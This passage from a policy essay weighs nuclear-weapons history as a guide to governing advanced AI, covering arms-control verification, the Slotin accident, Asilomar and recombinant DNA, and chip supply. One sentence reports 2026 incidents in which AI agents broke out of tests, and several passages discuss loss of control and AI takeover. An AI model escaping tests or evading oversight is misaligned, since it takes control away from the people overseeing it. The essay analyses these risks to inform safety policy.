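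Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what countries do with AI than who has it. They cite a Cold War agreement under which the American and Soviet navies kept their ships but restricted dangerous manoeuvres, and suggest that countries could similarly notify each other of AI accidents or large training runs. This approach may help with misuse by governments, but it would do much less about an AI that nobody can control, because having such an AI is itself dangerous.

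Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay in War on the Rocks, that nuclear analogies are misdirecting American policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The slogan is an odd choice because the original project spent years racing a German programme that never came close to building a bomb.

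Gibbons does find one part of the comparison helpful, because in both cases a great deal depends on one person's judgement. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and a few chief executives similarly decide alone whether to release AI models. Missiles could kill vast numbers of people within half an hour, whereas a released model does its harm later, when somebody misuses it. Some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree to a launch, and AI companies or their regulators could copy that rule without a treaty. Companies would also have more time to apply it, because hardly any model release has to happen within minutes.

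Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who both study nuclear policy, object that the comparison gives nuclear diplomacy too much credit. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval Politika published in Russian translation, gives many examples of countries that went without nuclear weapons for reasons other than treaties. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under American pressure. The cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland, and Israeli air strikes ended programmes in Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to build the bomb anyway. Since treaties were only part of the reason nuclear weapons did not spread further, they are weak grounds for expecting a similar treaty to restrain AI, which promises far more money.

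They add that no event like Hiroshima has turned abstract fear of AI into political action. The 2026 incidents in which agents broke out of tests were alarming but did little visible damage. A larger disaster might produce an agreement, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only 25 years after Hiroshima, when five countries had already built the bomb.

Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* doubts that regulation or international cooperation would do much for AI safety, because nuclear accidents happened even under state control. That conclusion doesn't follow, since accidents can lead to safer practices. In May 1946, Louis Slotin, a physicist at Los Alamos, was using a screwdriver to hold apart two parts of a bomb experiment. The screwdriver slipped, starting a brief chain reaction, and he died nine days later. The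 laboratory then switched from doing such experiments by hand to running them by remote control. The accident is a fairly good argument for safety rules, and for learning them while accidents are still small.

### What the defenders can save

Some defenders accept most of these differences and make a narrower claim. Panda himself thinks the nuclear record is a useful guide to verification. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), he and James McKeon complain that people borrowing from nuclear history often confuse two kinds of inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country isn't diverting material from its civil programme, while arms control treaties let rivals check each other's weapons against agreed limits. An agency that looks for hidden training runs in dozens of countries would resemble the IAEA, and a deal between Washington and Beijing would resemble an arms control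 treaty. They add that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technical problems have.

Daley gives the example of the 1963 test-ban negotiations, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each government chose its number based on how much doubt it would accept and how much spying it feared, and no seismologist had calculated that three inspections were too few or seven enough. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban and signed a treaty that still allowed underground tests.

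An agreement to declare large AI training runs would raise the same difficulty. Records of how a data centre uses its chips could reassure a rival but also reveal valuable secrets. Better AI would let inspectors catch more cheating but also infer more secrets from the same records, so governments might be less willing to hand the records over. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". It is a way to think about inspections and does not imply that China and the United States have the same reasons for restraint as the Cold War powers had.

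Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, is more hopeful. He thinks verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties if inspectors focus on chips and researchers develop the methods before governments need them. Developing them early seems reasonable, since the money wasted if nobody used them would be small compared with the harm of needing them and not having them.

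The nuclear powers also shared some safety technology. Klyman and Piliero say that the United States gave the Soviet Union knowledge of permissive action links, coded locks that stop unauthorised people from setting off a weapon. Each side was safer if the other's bombs were locked. For the same reason, AI developers could share ways of preventing a loss of control. Jeffrey Ding, another of the researchers in Hatz's review, found that nuclear rivals needed far more trust to share complicated safety technology, because explaining it could expose secrets. Alignment methods may well be complicated, and a method that makes AI more obedient may also make it more useful to an army.

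### Electricity or recombinant DNA?

Klyman and Piliero mention a list of 55 analogies for AI from researchers at Cambridge. Electricity is a popular one, and in several ways it fits better than fission. Private companies spread it, it became useful in almost every trade, and factories took decades to reorganise around it. It has also killed many people, but usually one or a few at a time, so engineers could learn from each death and add fuses and insulation. Anyone who starts from electricity therefore assumes that no single AI accident could be large enough to end this kind of learning. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for something close to that assumption, but the analogy itself is not evidence for it.

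Recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, is a better match for the danger of AGI. In 1974 biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments because the altered bacteria might spread disease. Bacteria, like AI models, can copy themselves. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with rules that became stricter with the possible danger. For some experiments researchers had to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. The American government issued similar rules in 1976 and later relaxed them as evidence grew that the work was safer than people had feared. By 1978 scientists had got bacteria to make human insulin.

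This is an encouraging precedent for a short pause, and it answers the worry that any pause must become permanent. But the biologists depended mostly on public grants, so the agencies that paid them could enforce the rules. The biologists also gave up little by waiting and didn't face rivals spending tens of billions of dollars. The rules didn't stop the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme from using the same methods. And since the fears turned out to be exaggerated, the episode can't show whether scientists would have stopped for good if the evidence had confirmed them.

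*Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford security research centre CISAC, compares the threat from AI to nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. It argues that AI does harm through uncertain chains of disruption, such as disinformation that erodes trust and algorithms that increase polarisation. The comparison is a useful correction to the idea of a single explosion, but it mainly describes a different danger from an AI takeover and gives no reason to think a takeover less likely.

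Nuclear technology is the only comparison that combines military rivalry, large civil benefits and a possible threat to civilisation, so its history is worth studying closely. But electricity is a better guide to how businesses will adopt AI, and recombinant DNA is a better one to how scientists might begin and end a pause.

### Which lessons carry over

A lesson from nuclear history is fairly safe to apply to AGI if the differences between the two cases strengthen it. Secrets leaked from Los Alamos even though it was a guarded town where the army read residents' mail. AI companies are more open, their employees move to rivals, and a thief who copied a finished model would have the product itself, not just the instructions for making it. Ord's conclusion about leaks therefore applies more strongly to AGI than to the bomb.

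For the same reason, nuclear failures are often more informative than nuclear successes. If inspectors can lose track of uranium in Iran, they could probably lose track of a copied AI model. Their success in other countries is much weaker evidence that they could keep track of AI, because a radioactive metal is easier to track than a model. Chips are an exception because almost all of the best ones come from one company, whereas many countries mine uranium. A pessimist about nuclear controls could therefore still be moderately hopeful about limiting new supplies of chips.

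Lessons about how people behave also carry over reasonably well. Nearly everyone stayed at Los Alamos after the German threat had gone, for reasons unrelated to the physics of uranium. AI developers who say they would stop under certain conditions should therefore write those conditions down early and let outsiders judge whether they have been met. This is only one case, as Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe warn in their study of early nuclear diplomacy. That is enough to justify a precaution that takes little effort, but not to predict what AI researchers will do.

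The inference that humanity handled the bomb and will therefore handle AGI is much weaker. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, suspects that people like historical analogies partly because the stories they choose have reassuring endings. The nuclear arms race is one such story, because the world has survived it so far. But the years without a nuclear war are compatible with either a small or a fairly large risk, and deterrence wouldn't protect against an AI that didn't fear retaliation.

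The harm done by retreating from nuclear power is a sound warning against rejecting some kinds of AI, such as a system that reads mammograms. Its worst mistakes would be terrible for some patients but limited in number, and doctors could correct or withdraw it. Rejecting such a system out of excessive fear could easily lead to more deaths than using it would. The same lesson applies to AGI only if its worst accident is also limited, and we cannot learn whether it is from the safety record of nuclear power stations, however long.
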